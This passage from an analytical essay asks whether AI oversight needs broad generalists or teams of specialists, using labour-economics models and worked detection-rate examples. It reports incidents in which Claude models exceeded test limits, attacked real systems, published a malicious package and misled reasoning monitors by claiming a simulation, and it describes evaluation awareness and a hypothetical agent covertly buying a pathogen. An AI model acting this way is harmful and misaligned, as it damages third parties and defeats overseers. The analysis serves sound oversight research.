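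For executives, by contrast, the effect of extra roles on reaching a top post became much stronger when Lazear compared each Stanford graduate with themselves at different times. In one version, the estimate was about thirteen times as large. He argues that people less suited to leadership take on more roles to make up for it, so comparisons between people understate how much the roles help. But people gain both roles and seniority as their careers go on, so some of the increase in the estimate may reflect promotion over time.

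The best evidence that people start out with balanced abilities comes from Sweden. In *All about balance?*, Aldén, Hammarstedt and Neuman (2017) measured balance from military enlistment records and found that people with balanced abilities were more likely to be self-employed. Most people enlist before they have had much of a career, and the varied jobs they take later can't have caused the balance measured at enlistment. This supports Lazear's claim about balance more directly than counting roles does, but it doesn't show whether work can add to people's initial balance.

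Working in a small firm may broaden people's skills. Bublitz and Noseleit found that, among employees who had never changed employer, long-serving employees in small firms tended to use more skills than newcomers, while those in large firms tended to use fewer. This suggests that people in small firms learn new skills over time, although Bublitz and Noseleit couldn't rule out that the pattern came from differences in who stayed. They also report that Stuetzer found evidence for both investment and endowment, which is probably the most sensible reading of the dispute.

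### Whether breadth pays for founders

Under Lazear's model, founders with varied careers should earn more than other founders, but if their careers are varied just because they like variety, they should earn less. Åstebro and Thompson tested this in a 2004 survey of 830 Canadian inventors who had asked an advice centre to evaluate an invention, and 300 other Canadians. People who had worked in six or more occupational fields were 22 percentage points more likely to have owned a business than people who had worked in only one. But among the self-employed, those with six or more fields had household incomes about $16,000 a year lower than those with one.

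This counts against Lazear, but the data are rough. Household income includes a spouse's earnings, and about a quarter of the sample didn't report it. Åstebro and Thompson also couldn't tell whether people had gained their varied experience before or after starting a business, and some may have moved between occupations because their businesses kept failing. Their direct measures of taste were attitudes to risk and resilience to setbacks, neither of which shows whether someone likes variety. They did find that risk-averse people had less varied careers, which is hard to reconcile with Hsieh and colleagues' proposal that risk-averse people build balanced skills as insurance.

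Other evidence on earnings is mixed. In the Stanford data, founders held almost 25% of the jobs in the highest income bracket and fewer than 5% in the lowest, as Lazear had predicted. This shows that some founders earn a lot, but it doesn't show that founders with balanced skills do. Hessels and colleagues cite a Swedish study by Toft-Kehler and colleagues in which firms did better financially when the people running them had more varied experience.

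More varied careers were associated with higher pay among American chief executives but lower household income among Canadian inventors. Selection may explain some of the difference, because the American data include only people who had reached the top of a large company and so leave out people with varied but unsuccessful careers.

Earnings may also be the wrong measure. In *Invention Quality and Entrepreneurial Earnings*, Astebro and Yong studied 770 inventors who had brought their own inventions to market. Inventors who had worked in a greater variety of occupations or industries tended to have better inventions, but those who had worked in fewer industries tended to earn more. For oversight, the quality of the work matters more than what the person earns from it, so the result on invention quality is probably the closer parallel.

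### Why the source of breadth matters for overseers

If varied work makes people broad, automating that work will leave fewer broad people some years later. Suppose each Stanford graduate had held one fewer role. If Lazear's estimate measures cause and effect, founding jobs would have fallen from 6.6% of all jobs to about 5.6%. But if the people with many roles were already broad before they held them, removing one role would have changed very little. This is only an illustration, and figures for founders can't be applied to overseers.

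A taste for variety would also make supply less sensitive to automation, because people who like varied work would still look for it and might accept an oversight job that pays less than they could earn elsewhere. But liking variety doesn't make someone competent, and a person who has moved through six occupations may not be good at any of them.

Overseers also have to learn more of their breadth than these studies of founders might suggest. The Swedish records measured abilities, not knowledge of particular fields such as computer networking or epidemiology. Somebody with balanced abilities might learn several fields quickly but would still have to learn them, so training would matter for overseers even if the endowment explanation were right about founders. People with the right aptitudes might just need fewer jobs to learn from, or learn more from courses.

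They wouldn't have to change employers to do it. Lazear told Lee (2010), who was writing for Stanford's business school, that organisations as different as the military, General Electric and small family businesses groom future leaders by moving them through different areas. An AI company or an audit firm could train overseers the same way, as long as it still had people doing the work in each area.

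## Whether an overseer is only as good as their weakest skill

An AI company that moves people between departments to make them broader overseers gives up some of the depth they would have gained by staying in one. That makes sense only if one person with several skills can catch failures that several people with one skill each would miss. Lazear assumes something like this about founders in his weakest-skill rule. Whether it holds for overseers depends on the kind of failure and on how well people share findings.

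### From founder to overseer

The following application of Lazear's model to oversight is an inference. Each skill is knowledge of one field, such as network engineering or biology, and the overseer's output is the share of serious failures they catch. Their alternative is a specialist job, such as security engineering. λ is what an employer will pay for a broad overseer per unit of knowledge in the overseer's weakest field.

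Lazear's point that founders must be able to judge the people they hire has a parallel in oversight. An overseer deciding whether to shut a system down may have a worrying report from a biologist and a reassuring one from a security engineer. If the overseer can't follow the biology, they have to guess how seriously to take the biologist's report.

The comparison with founders is weaker for people who watch for trouble than for people who decide what to do about it. In Lazear's formula, a founder's weakest skill limits the whole firm, but a biologist on an oversight team who recognises a dangerous output can raise the alarm even if the team's head knows no biology. When an organisation divides up oversight as Gaube and colleagues describe, most people can do their part with one main skill. One role is a compliance officer who monitors communication between operators and developers, presumably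 because findings can get lost between them.

An overseer's weakest point may also be a lack of control rather than a missing skill. Gaube and colleagues argue that to intervene, a person needs both the understanding to see that action is necessary and enough control to take it. Someone who knows three fields well but has no authority to stop the system can't prevent anything, and teaching them a fourth field won't change that.

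### Failures that one field can reveal

An AI agent that handles orders for a laboratory might secretly try to buy a restricted pathogen. A biologist might recognise the order, a security engineer might notice that the agent used a stolen password, and a machine learning researcher might read the agent's written reasoning and find a plan to hide the purchase. Any one of these signs is reason enough to stop the agent. The skills are substitutes, so the team does well if at least one person is good at their own part.

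Now suppose that the agent is more careful. It orders ordinary materials that would be useful together only in a project the laboratory isn't running. It logs in with a valid password that somebody gave it for a different task, and it writes down a plausible but oddly brief reason. Each specialist sees something slightly unusual that they would normally ignore. Only a person or team that puts the three signs together has good reason to act, so the skills are complements. The weakest-skill rule could hold for this kind of failure.

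Real cases often fall between the two, because evidence from one field may be ambiguous until someone in another explains it. An open internet connection was a mistake in the tests behind Anthropic's four incidents, but AISI deliberately enabled one in its own test. A network engineer could find the connection in both cases without knowing which was a mistake.

Acting on single signs also produces false alarms. If three specialists each wrongly object to 5% of harmless cases, independently of one another, about 14% of those cases will draw at least one objection. If the team acts only when all three object, it stops about one harmless case in 8,000, but it misses every failure that shows up in only one or two fields. An organisation that can tolerate few interruptions will therefore want people to combine signs even where one sign could have been enough.

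### A worked example with three fields

Suppose, using made-up figures, that a failure leaves one sign in each of three fields. Three specialists each have a 0.9 probability of spotting the sign in their own field. A generalist working alone has a 0.7 probability of spotting each sign. Spotting one sign doesn't affect the chance of spotting the others.

If any one sign is enough to detect the failure, the specialists miss it only when all three miss their sign, which happens 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time. The generalist misses all three signs 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. The specialists therefore detect 99.9% of failures and the generalist detects 97.3%.

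If catching the failure takes all three signs, the specialists also have to bring their findings together. This takes two hand-offs, from the first specialist to the second and from the second to the third. Let h be the probability that a hand-off succeeds, meaning that the finding reaches the next person and that they understand it well enough to use it. The two detection rates are then:

team of specialists = 0.9³ × h² = 0.729h²

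generalist = 0.7³ = 0.343

The generalist wins when h is below about 0.69, the square root of 0.343/0.729.

| What it takes to catch the failure | Three specialists | One generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sign | 99.9% | 97.3% |
| All three signs, hand-offs never fail | 72.9% | 34.3% |
| All three signs, h = 0.8 | 46.7% | 34.3% |
| All three signs, h = 0.5 | 18.2% | 34.3% |

At h = 0.5, the generalist catches more failures overall as long as at least 14% of them are the difficult kind that need all three signs, because the team is only slightly better at catching the rest.

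The example supports a softer version of the weakest-skill rule. Balance helps when catching a failure takes all three signs. The generalist catches 34.3% of these failures, while a lopsided person whose chances are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the same total, catches 24.3%. Raising the lopsided person's weakest chance from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 8.1 percentage points to their detection rate. Raising one of their strong chances from 0.9 to 1 adds 2.7 points, whereas under Lazear's strict rule it would add nothing. Where any one sign is enough, the lopsided person does better than the generalist, at 99.3% against 97.3%.

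The strict rule holds exactly if some failures are obscure in every field and others are plain in every field, so that a person who spots the sign in their weakest field always spots the other two. Their chance of spotting all three signs is then their chance in their weakest field, and their chance of spotting at least one is their chance in their strongest. These are the min and max in Lazear's two income formulas. Under this assumption, the team catches 0.9h² of the failures that need all three signs and the generalist catches 0.7, so the generalist catches more whenever h is below 0.88. How well the rule describes oversight therefore depends partly on whether failures that are hard to see in one field also tend to be hard to see in the others, which nobody appears to have measured.

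If checking one field takes a day whoever does it, three specialists and one generalist both need three days of work per case, so comparing them is fair. With nine days of work, three generalists could each examine the whole case. If their mistakes were independent, at least one of them would put all three signs together 72% of the time, almost as often as specialists whose hand-offs never fail. The real gain would be smaller, because three people with the same training would probably overlook many of the same things.

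### When specialists need a broad colleague

Work that is only as good as its weakest part doesn't necessarily require people with broad skills. Becker and Murphy's *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1994, first published 1992) starts from a formula much like Lazear's, in which production requires many tasks and total output equals the output of the task done worst. Yet in their model most people should specialise. A team of n people divides the tasks equally, and each person gets better at their share by concentrating on it, so output per person rises with n. The formula applies to the team's output, so no one member needs every skill.

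What limits specialisation in this model is the cost of coordinating people. Becker and Murphy expected larger teams to have more members who shirk, more who hold up the work to get a bigger share, and more breakdowns because somebody passed on misleading information. They wrote the net output per person as

B(H, n) − C(n)

where B is the benefit of specialising, H is general knowledge and C is the coordination cost. The best team size is the point at which the benefit of one more specialist no longer exceeds the extra cost. Suppose that B grows with the square root of team size and C in proportion to team size. If coordination then becomes twice as expensive, the best team is a quarter of the size, and each member has to cover four times as many tasks.

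The example of children's doctors shows why breadth is useful when someone first brings in a problem. Paediatricians would learn more about each disease if they specialised in it, but parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several specialists. So most paediatricians stay broad, and more of them specialise in diseases such as cancer that take a lot of knowledge to detect and treat. Someone who finds a strange entry in an AI system's log may be just as unsure whom to ask.

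The investment needed to learn a second field matters too. Becker and Murphy noted that more people were taking degrees in both law and economics, which reduces the need for lawyers and economists to coordinate. Joint training was less common in health economics because a medical degree takes a much larger investment. By the same reasoning, an employer would probably leave virology to a specialist rather than look for a security engineer who also has a virology doctorate.

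Becker and Murphy also give a reason to expect demand for generalists to fall over time. In their model, growing knowledge makes larger and more specialised teams worthwhile. At most 15% of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% of American physicians when they wrote. If research on AI systems follows medicine, oversight will split into narrower jobs unless coordination costs also rise. Hand-off costs matter in economic models of AI adoption for a similar reason.

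Luis Garicano's 2000 model of knowledge hierarchies deals more directly with the problem of knowing whom to ask. Garicano showed that a hierarchy makes sense when people can't recognise what kind of problem they have and so can't take it straight to the right specialist. Front-line workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the rest upward to people with rarer knowledge. Each of those people can help many workers, so the organisation doesn't have to teach everyone everything, but helping takes time away from production.

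An oversight team could work this way, with monitors handling routine alerts and passing the puzzling ones to a colleague with broader skills. But the model fits oversight less well because Garicano's workers know when they are stuck, and specialists overseeing an AI system may not. If a failure appears only as a slightly odd sign in each of three fields, each specialist may think they have dealt with their own part and pass nothing up. If they pass on every oddity instead, the broader colleague runs out of time.

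People don't always find the right structure, even in simple settings. Klockmann, von Schenk and von Siemens (2021) tested Garicano's idea in a laboratory experiment in which members of a group chose what knowledge to acquire. When the work needed diverse knowledge, the efficient arrangement was for one member to become a manager, learn the rare material and help the others. Most groups eventually found an efficient division of labour, but some settled on an inefficient one. An AI company can avoid part of this difficulty by assigning the roles. Oversight shared between a developer, an outside auditor and a regulator is closer to the experiment, because nobody is in charge of all three.

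The worked example shows what a broad colleague adds. Suppose the three specialists succeed in only 60% of hand-offs between themselves, so they catch 26% of the failures that need all three signs. Now suppose they each report to a coordinator who knows something about all three fields. This takes three hand-offs instead of two, but if each succeeds 85% of the time, the team catches 0.729 × 0.85³ = 45% of these failures, more than either the specialists or the generalist could catch alone. The team does better than the lone generalist as long as each hand-off succeeds more than 78% of the time.

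This coordinator needs only to understand three reports and notice that they are related, which takes less knowledge than doing all three investigations. Hessels and colleagues found that varied experience helped founders but an even balance of skills did not, and the same pattern would make sense for coordinators. An AI tool might also connect some of the reports, if somebody can check its work. If a coordinator is enough, employers need far fewer generalists than if every overseer had to be one.

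### The security-test incidents as a test

The four episodes in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems involved both kinds of work. Stopping the attacks could have taken knowledge of just one field. Anthropic tested various safeguards against the three incidents it studied in depth and found that the cyberattack filters on its released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three. Such a filter can detect an attack without determining whether the model believed it was in a simulation.

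Monitors that read the models' written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness did worse. They would have missed the most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, because the model's reasoning persuaded them that the environment was a simulation. A human reader who knew a lot about model behaviour but little about networks might have made the same mistake.

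Explaining the three incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations took knowledge of more than one field. When Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026, it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment. The models had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, and Anthropic took this as evidence that they believed it. In September it withdrew that interpretation and concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

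Some of the evidence for the change came from knowledge of networks. Investigators had to establish that the connection was open and identify what Mythos 5 had seen that should have revealed this. They showed the outputs from the incident, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified evidence of real systems in its reasoning in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions.

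Judging how serious the behaviour was required knowledge of security. Mythos 5 had looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which Anthropic considered an unlikely part of any such exercise. Fifteen outside systems then installed the malicious package, but Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that deliberately install new packages in isolation to check them. One of these companies still suffered a real break-in, because its scanner leaked credentials that the model used to get into a live database.

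Anthropic tested whether the model's stated belief explained its actions by editing the transcript and rerunning the model from the point where it was about to commit to the malicious package. With stronger evidence that the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. The model gave up its original route to publishing the package only when the transcript stated outright that the server was on the public internet. Designing this test took experience with model behaviour, as well as knowing how to rerun a model from the middle of a transcript and which technical details make a server look real.

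Still, this doesn't show that one person has to know all three fields. Anthropic blamed the mistaken July reading partly on its hurry to disclose the incidents, and it corrected the reading by spending more time and using more methods, which a team of specialists can do. Anthropic also gave METR, the outside evaluator, access to a wide range of transcripts and allowed its employees to share confidential information with METR's investigators. In the worked example, such access raises h.

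Anthropic published its assessment of the incident in AISI's own test alongside an independent one by AISI researchers. For the independent assessment, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran versions of the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking the people it was targeting were simulated, and it often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

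One recommendation is that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A rule like this can partly replace breadth of skill, since an evaluator can follow it without being able to judge how real the environment looked. Organisations that turn hard judgements into rules need fewer people who can make those judgements, although somebody with the relevant knowledge still has to write the rules.

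### What breadth cannot fix

All the detection rates in the worked example apply only when there are signs to find. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, and an overseer who knows more fields still can't detect behaviour that didn't occur.

AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues added in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some were weakening faster than they had anticipated. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to a Chinese news article about the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

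The 96% figure measures how often the model considered the possibility, not how often it changed its behaviour. Anthropic's own audits of the same model come closer to measuring changes in behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness altered the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, evaluators can't correct their results for this effect.

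Suppose half of the failures a model would have in real use never show up in tests. When any one sign is enough, the three specialists' detection rate falls from 99.9% to 50%, and the generalist's from 97.3% to 49%. More skill can't raise either rate above 50%. More realistic tests might, and so might watching the model in real use, although by then a failure can do real harm.

Anthropic ran into this problem when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and tested newer models in it. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation. Even someone who understood networks, security and model behaviour perfectly couldn't tell from those runs alone what the newer models would do on the real internet.

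A field in which nobody is very good yet can also hold a team back. Anthropic found that the wording of its questions changed the models' answers, and that one of its tools for explaining a model's internal activity can produce made-up claims. Suppose, in the worked example, that even the best specialist in model behaviour spots the relevant sign only 40% of the time. Even if its hand-offs never fail, the team then catches at most about 32% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4) of the failures that require all three signs to detect. Better research methods would help such a team more than staff with broader skills.

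Breadth may be more useful in deciding what to test. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had never tested its models on a security exercise that contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted limits. Someone who knew how such exercises go wrong and how models justify their actions might have thought of one, though that is easy to suppose in hindsight. Anthropic has since added a test of this kind and thinks other gaps probably remain.

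## How automation changes the pay for breadth and for depth

People will become broad overseers only if breadth pays more than specializing in their best skill, and automation can change the pay for both. Lazear's formulas include a separate variable for the pay for breadth but not for a fall in specialist pay, because he measured each skill by what it earns in a specialist job.

### The choice rule with prices

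The following extension isn't in Lazear's work. Let x1 and x2 measure the skills themselves, and let p1 and p2 be what employers pay a specialist per unit of each. A person then chooses breadth if

λ min[x1, x2] > max[p1x1, p2x2]

With both prices at 1, this is Lazear's rule.

At λ = 2 and full prices, someone with skills of 0.8 and 0.3 would earn 0.6 as a generalist and 0.8 as a specialist, so they specialise. If AI then does much of the work in their stronger field and p1 falls to 0.6, the specialist job pays only 0.48. They switch to generalist work and earn 0.6, a quarter less than before, with the same skills. If λ also falls to 1.5, generalist work pays only 0.45, so they stay in the specialist job.

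The same reasoning works for a whole population whose two skills are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Among people who are better at the first skill, the share choosing breadth is 1 − p1/λ. Among the others it is 1 − p2/λ. Each group is half the population, so

share choosing breadth = 1 − (p1 + p2)/(2λ)

as long as λ is at least as high as both prices. The last column of the table counts only those generalists who have both skills above 0.5.

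| Prices | The 0.8/0.3 person as specialist | The same person as generalist | Share choosing breadth | Share choosing breadth with both skills above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 = 1, λ = 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 50% | 25% |
| p1 = 0.6, λ = 2 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 60% | 25% |
| p1 = 0.6, λ = 1.6 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 50% | 23.8% |
| p1 = 0.6, λ = 1.5 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 47% | 22.9% |

When the pay for the first skill (p1) falls and the pay for breadth (λ) doesn't, the number of generalists grows by a fifth. But each new generalist's weaker skill is at most half as high as their stronger one, so none of them has both skills above 0.5.

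λ probably wouldn't stay at 2, because it is partly a market price. If employers want a fixed number of generalists, the extra applicants push λ down until the pool is back to half the population, which happens at λ = 1.6. The pool is then as large as it was before automation, but it has lost one in twenty of the people who are good at both skills. Those people are strongest in the field that AI hasn't touched, and they leave to specialise in it. An employer who counted applicants would see no change.

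The pool grows only if specialist pay falls further, on average, than λ does. Several economic models bear on which falls further, but none is about AI oversight, so applying them to overseers is an inference.

### Which tasks AI takes over

Automation doesn't necessarily lower the pay for a specialist skill. Forty years ago, American accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of routine work that computers could take over. Accounting clerks' wages have since risen by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% and their employment rose by 175%.

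Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, attribute the difference to which tasks computers took over. Accounting software removed filing and simple arithmetic, which left clerks with difficult reconciliations that fewer people can do. Scanners and inventory systems removed the tracking and pricing calculations that had required training, which left counting and stocking shelves, work that more people can do. Removing simple tasks therefore raises pay and reduces the number of people qualified for the job, while removing expert tasks does the opposite.

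Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018 by scoring each task on how specialised the vocabulary in its description was. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18% and its employment fell. The number of tasks had a separate effect. An occupation that loses tasks has less work to offer and tends to lose both pay and jobs.

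p1 falls if AI takes over the hard part of a specialist's work. If AI takes over only the easy part, p1 rises for those who can still do the job, and they have less reason to broaden their skills. Oversight work can change in the same way. When Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million flagged transcripts, people were presumably left with the harder cases. That could raise the pay for overseers while reducing the number of people who qualify.

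More recent evidence supports only part of the theory. Klein Teeselink and Carey used hundreds of millions of job postings from 39 countries to distinguish automation that raises the expertise an occupation requires from automation that lowers it. According to *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), only the second kind predicts stagnant wages and job losses. The wage result fits the theory, but the job losses don't, because easier entry should have increased employment. The loss of tasks may have outweighed that effect. The test also has limited statistical power because it compares only 39 countries.

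A bigger problem for applying the theory to breadth is that it ranks workers on a single scale, where the more expert can do the work of the less expert but not the reverse. A biologist and a network engineer can't be ranked this way because neither can do the other's work.

*Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) replaces the single scale with a portfolio in which each worker has a separate skill for each type of task. Each job bundles several tasks, and the worker must do them all, including the ones they are bad at. If AI takes over one task, the worker divides the freed time among the others in proportion to their importance. For example, if a job is 20% document processing, 40% client meetings, 10% planning and 30% negotiation, automating the document processing turns it into 50% meetings, 12.5% planning and 37.5% negotiation.

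In this model, a strong skill can partly make up for a weak one. In a job with two equally important tasks, Lazear's 800/400 person would produce as much as someone with about 566 in each skill, compared with 400 in each under the weakest-skill rule.

The change in a job's content then has a simple effect on a worker's wage:

change in log wage = weight of the automated task × (average skill in the remaining tasks − skill in the automated task)

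Skills are measured in logarithms, and the average uses the job's new weights. In the example, document processing had a weight of 0.2, so a worker whose skill in it is 0.5 below their average in the other tasks gains about 10%, and one whose skill is 0.5 above that average loses about 10%. Two people with the same title, pay and exposure to AI can therefore fare very differently. Changes in productivity and prices also affect everyone in the occupation.

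Freund and Mann simulated how wages in the United States would change if language models automated part of the work, mostly information processing. They grouped about 19,000 task descriptions into 38 types and estimated workers' skills from the jobs and wages recorded in a long-running survey. The 2025 version held the price of each occupation's output fixed. Freund and Mann (2026) let those prices adjust and found that moderate exposure to AI raises wages on average and high exposure lowers them. The return to social skills rises and the return to analytical skills falls. Low earners do slightly better because analytical skills are more common among high earners.

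Many potential overseers are analytical specialists, so a lower return to analytical skill would mean a lower p1 for them. Someone who is good at network analysis and fairly good at dealing with people might then look for work that uses both. But much of oversight is analytical too, so λ could fall at the same time. The simulation treats each person's skills as fixed, so it can't show whether anyone would respond by learning a second field.

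### Whether a job stays in one piece

Freund and Mann assume that the tasks left after automation stay together in one job. An employer might instead divide them among several jobs, and then no one would be paid extra for being able to do them all.

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks, where AI can either assist a person with one task or do it alone while the person does the other. The outcome depends on how hard the tasks are to separate. If they are easy to separate, AI takes over one and the human job narrows. Workers then face the usual losses from automation when demand for the product doesn't respond much to its price. If the tasks are hard to separate, the person keeps doing both with AI's help, and keeping the tasks together protects their share of the revenue.

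In a Princeton webinar summarized in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano named three things that can keep a job's tasks bundled. The tasks may have to be coordinated, knowledge from one may help with another, or only their joint result may be measurable. For example, radiologists read scans but also talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide hard cases. Their specialty is still among the best paid, ten years after the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warned that machines would displace them. Garicano thinks the real threat to workers is unbundling. If coordination becomes easier, AI does more of the tasks and the jobs that remain can be filled by many people, so pay collapses.

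Oversight probably includes both kinds of bundle. Sorting routine alerts is easy to separate from other work. Investigating Anthropic's security-test incidents was harder to divide, because what the investigators learned about the network changed how they read the model's reasoning. λ might therefore fall for people who sort alerts but not for people who investigate. Garicano also expects a near-term shortage of people who understand an organisation's workflows, its AI tools and the people affected, which is a kind of breadth, though he concedes that there is little good research on which bundles will survive.

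A hospital example in Joshua Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* comes closer to oversight. Before AI reads the images, a radiologist classifies them and consults with physicians, while a technical employee handles quality assurance and the governance of AI models. Once it does, the hospital can give both consulting and model governance to one clinician or divide them between two specialists. Gans writes that the broad role "rewards breadth", while the split rewards people for what they do comparatively best. In either case, the person governing the model is an overseer. The same technology can therefore raise or lower the pay for a broad overseer, depending on whether a manager combines the two tasks or separates them.

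*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) formally models the trade-off in deciding who should do an easy task. Giving it to an expert uses up expensive time, but giving it to someone else means that person has to reconstruct what the expert had already done. In the model, automation splits a job when the machine has standardised interfaces. It can widen a job when the user needs to know the context to run the machine, at least for jobs in the middle of the range of expertise. AI that only makes context easier to pass on can change which tasks are grouped into a job without automating any of them.

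By this logic, a monitoring tool that produces the same kind of alert for everyone would lead companies to divide oversight into narrow jobs. A tool for questioning a model about one strange episode would be more useful to someone who already knew the case, and it could broaden that person's job.

Gans also assumes that a job's wage depends on its most expert task. If employers pay this way, a worker who adds a second, weaker field earns nothing extra for it, even when the job depends on that field. The founder in Lazear's theory, by contrast, gains only from improving the weaker skill. The comparison is loose because Gans orders tasks by expertise rather than by field, but it suggests that people may have too little reason to broaden their skills in jobs that need breadth.

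### When a broad job costs less

Employers have their own reason to avoid broad jobs. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* by Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), workers are paid for every skill their job needs during every hour they work, even though they use only some of those skills at a time. A university pays a professor's full rate for the minutes spent wiping the board. The cost of one worker is

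cost = (sum of the skills needed) × (time for the tasks + time to hand the work on)

Splitting a job leaves less skill idle but adds a hand-off. This is much like Becker and Murphy's trade-off between specialisation and coordination, applied to which tasks belong in one job.

Demirer and colleagues give an example with three tasks. Task 1 needs a skill of 3 and takes one unit of time, plus three units to hand on. Task 2 needs a skill of 1 and takes two units, plus half a unit to hand on. Task 3 needs a skill of 2 and takes two units, with no hand-off because it comes last. If hand-offs took no time, three specialists would be cheapest, at a total of 9. With hand-offs, the three specialists cost 18.5, and giving tasks 1 and 2 to the same person is slightly cheaper, at 18. One person doing everything would cost 30.

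The first row of the table below is their example. Each later row adds an invented effect of AI to the row before it.

| Effect of AI on task 1 | Three separate jobs | Tasks 1 and 2 in one job | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5 | 18 | One broader job |
| Skill needed falls from 3 to 1 | 10.5 | 11 | Separate jobs |
| Time needed also falls from 1 to 0.2 | 9.7 | 9.4 | One broader job |
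| Hand-off time also falls from 3 to 2 | 8.7 | 9.4 | Separate jobs |

When task 1 needs less skill, someone can be hired to do it at a lower wage, so splitting the job is worthwhile despite a long hand-off. When task 1 also becomes very short, the worker's second skill goes unused only briefly, and a broader job makes sense again. If the hand-off then becomes easier, splitting is favoured once more. The job has narrowed, widened and narrowed again, although AI improved at every step. Demirer and colleagues likewise conclude that their theory doesn't predict whether jobs will become broader. Under the theory, the answer depends on how much skill, time and coordination AI removes, which somebody would have to measure.

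Their model also bears more directly on the demand for overseers. AI can carry out several steps in a row, which they call a chain, and a person checks only the last output, so nobody needs any skill in the steps in between. As AI becomes more reliable, firms save money by lengthening the chains and removing checks. When a chain fails in the model, it has to be run again. An undetected failure that harms somebody outside the firm doesn't appear in the firm's costs, so a firm that followed the model would employ too few people to check for such failures.

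### Who handles the hard problems

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) is more definite about which roles people will move into. It starts from Garicano's hierarchy, in which workers pass the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable colleagues, called solvers, and adds AI agents that all have the same level of knowledge. What happens to people depends on that level.

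If the agents know about as much as the human workers did, the best solvers move to supporting AI production, where they can apply their knowledge to a lot of cheap work. The remaining human workers have to get help from less knowledgeable people, so the best of the workers become solvers. Firms become smaller and less productive. The most knowledgeable people gain, and the least knowledgeable lose.

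If the AI agents instead know as much as the solvers did, the least knowledgeable workers take their problems to them. The weakest human solvers go back to routine production. Firms become larger and more productive, and the least and most knowledgeable people gain.

People who take on the puzzling cases in oversight resemble solvers. If so, AI would first draw more people into this work and later push some of them out. The early increase wouldn't make the average solver better, because the newcomers know less than the people they join. But the parallel is limited, because knowledge in this model has only one dimension, as expertise does for Autor and Thompson. The model is also about solving problems, and it has no agents that mislead the people they work for.

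Ide and Talamàs find that who gains from AI also depends on whether it can work alone or, for technical or legal reasons, can only advise. The least knowledgeable people gain most from AI that only advises, because it helps them without competing for their work. The most knowledgeable do better when AI can work alone, because an AI adviser competes with them. Total output is also higher when AI can work alone. A law that limited AI to advising could therefore make deep expertise pay less than it would if AI could work alone, which would weaken one reason to specialise.

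λ itself may not move in the same direction for every kind of generalist. Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, argue that language models reduce the cost of "generalist cognition". Someone whose main value is knowing a little about many subjects now competes with a chatbot. But Hasan and colleagues expect the capacity to oversee AI to become more valuable, as a complement to all that cheap thinking. λ could then fall for general advisers while it rises for overseers. This is a conceptual argument without an estimate of either effect. One of its examples also leans towards teams: at the bank Morgan Stanley, a multidisciplinary group governs the tool that writes up advisers' client meetings.

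### Evidence on whether jobs are getting broader

Changes in job boundaries are only beginning to show up in data. Demirer and colleagues tested their predictions about which steps AI performs, but not their predictions about how firms redraw jobs, because AI tools had not been widely available for long enough.

Employers are at least changing what jobs contain. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) analysed 9.4 million American job postings from January 2021 to June 2025, sampled from more than 188 million. They estimated each posting's exposure, meaning the share of its tasks that generative AI could do much faster at the same quality. Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 onward, shifts in hiring towards less exposed jobs accounted for 52% of the decline, changes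 in the tasks within comparable jobs accounted for 39.5%, and the rest came from the two happening together. But a job can lose exposed tasks without becoming broader or narrower, so these results don't show which way λ is moving.

*The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of 750 million Chinese job advertisements, comes closer to measuring breadth. It ranks pairs of tasks by how quickly they have begun to appear in the same advertisement, comparing late 2023 with the first four months of 2026. The paper rightly leaves this ranking out of its main text, because advertisements are full of stock phrases about coordinating and reporting, and two tasks may appear together because a recruiter copied a longer template.

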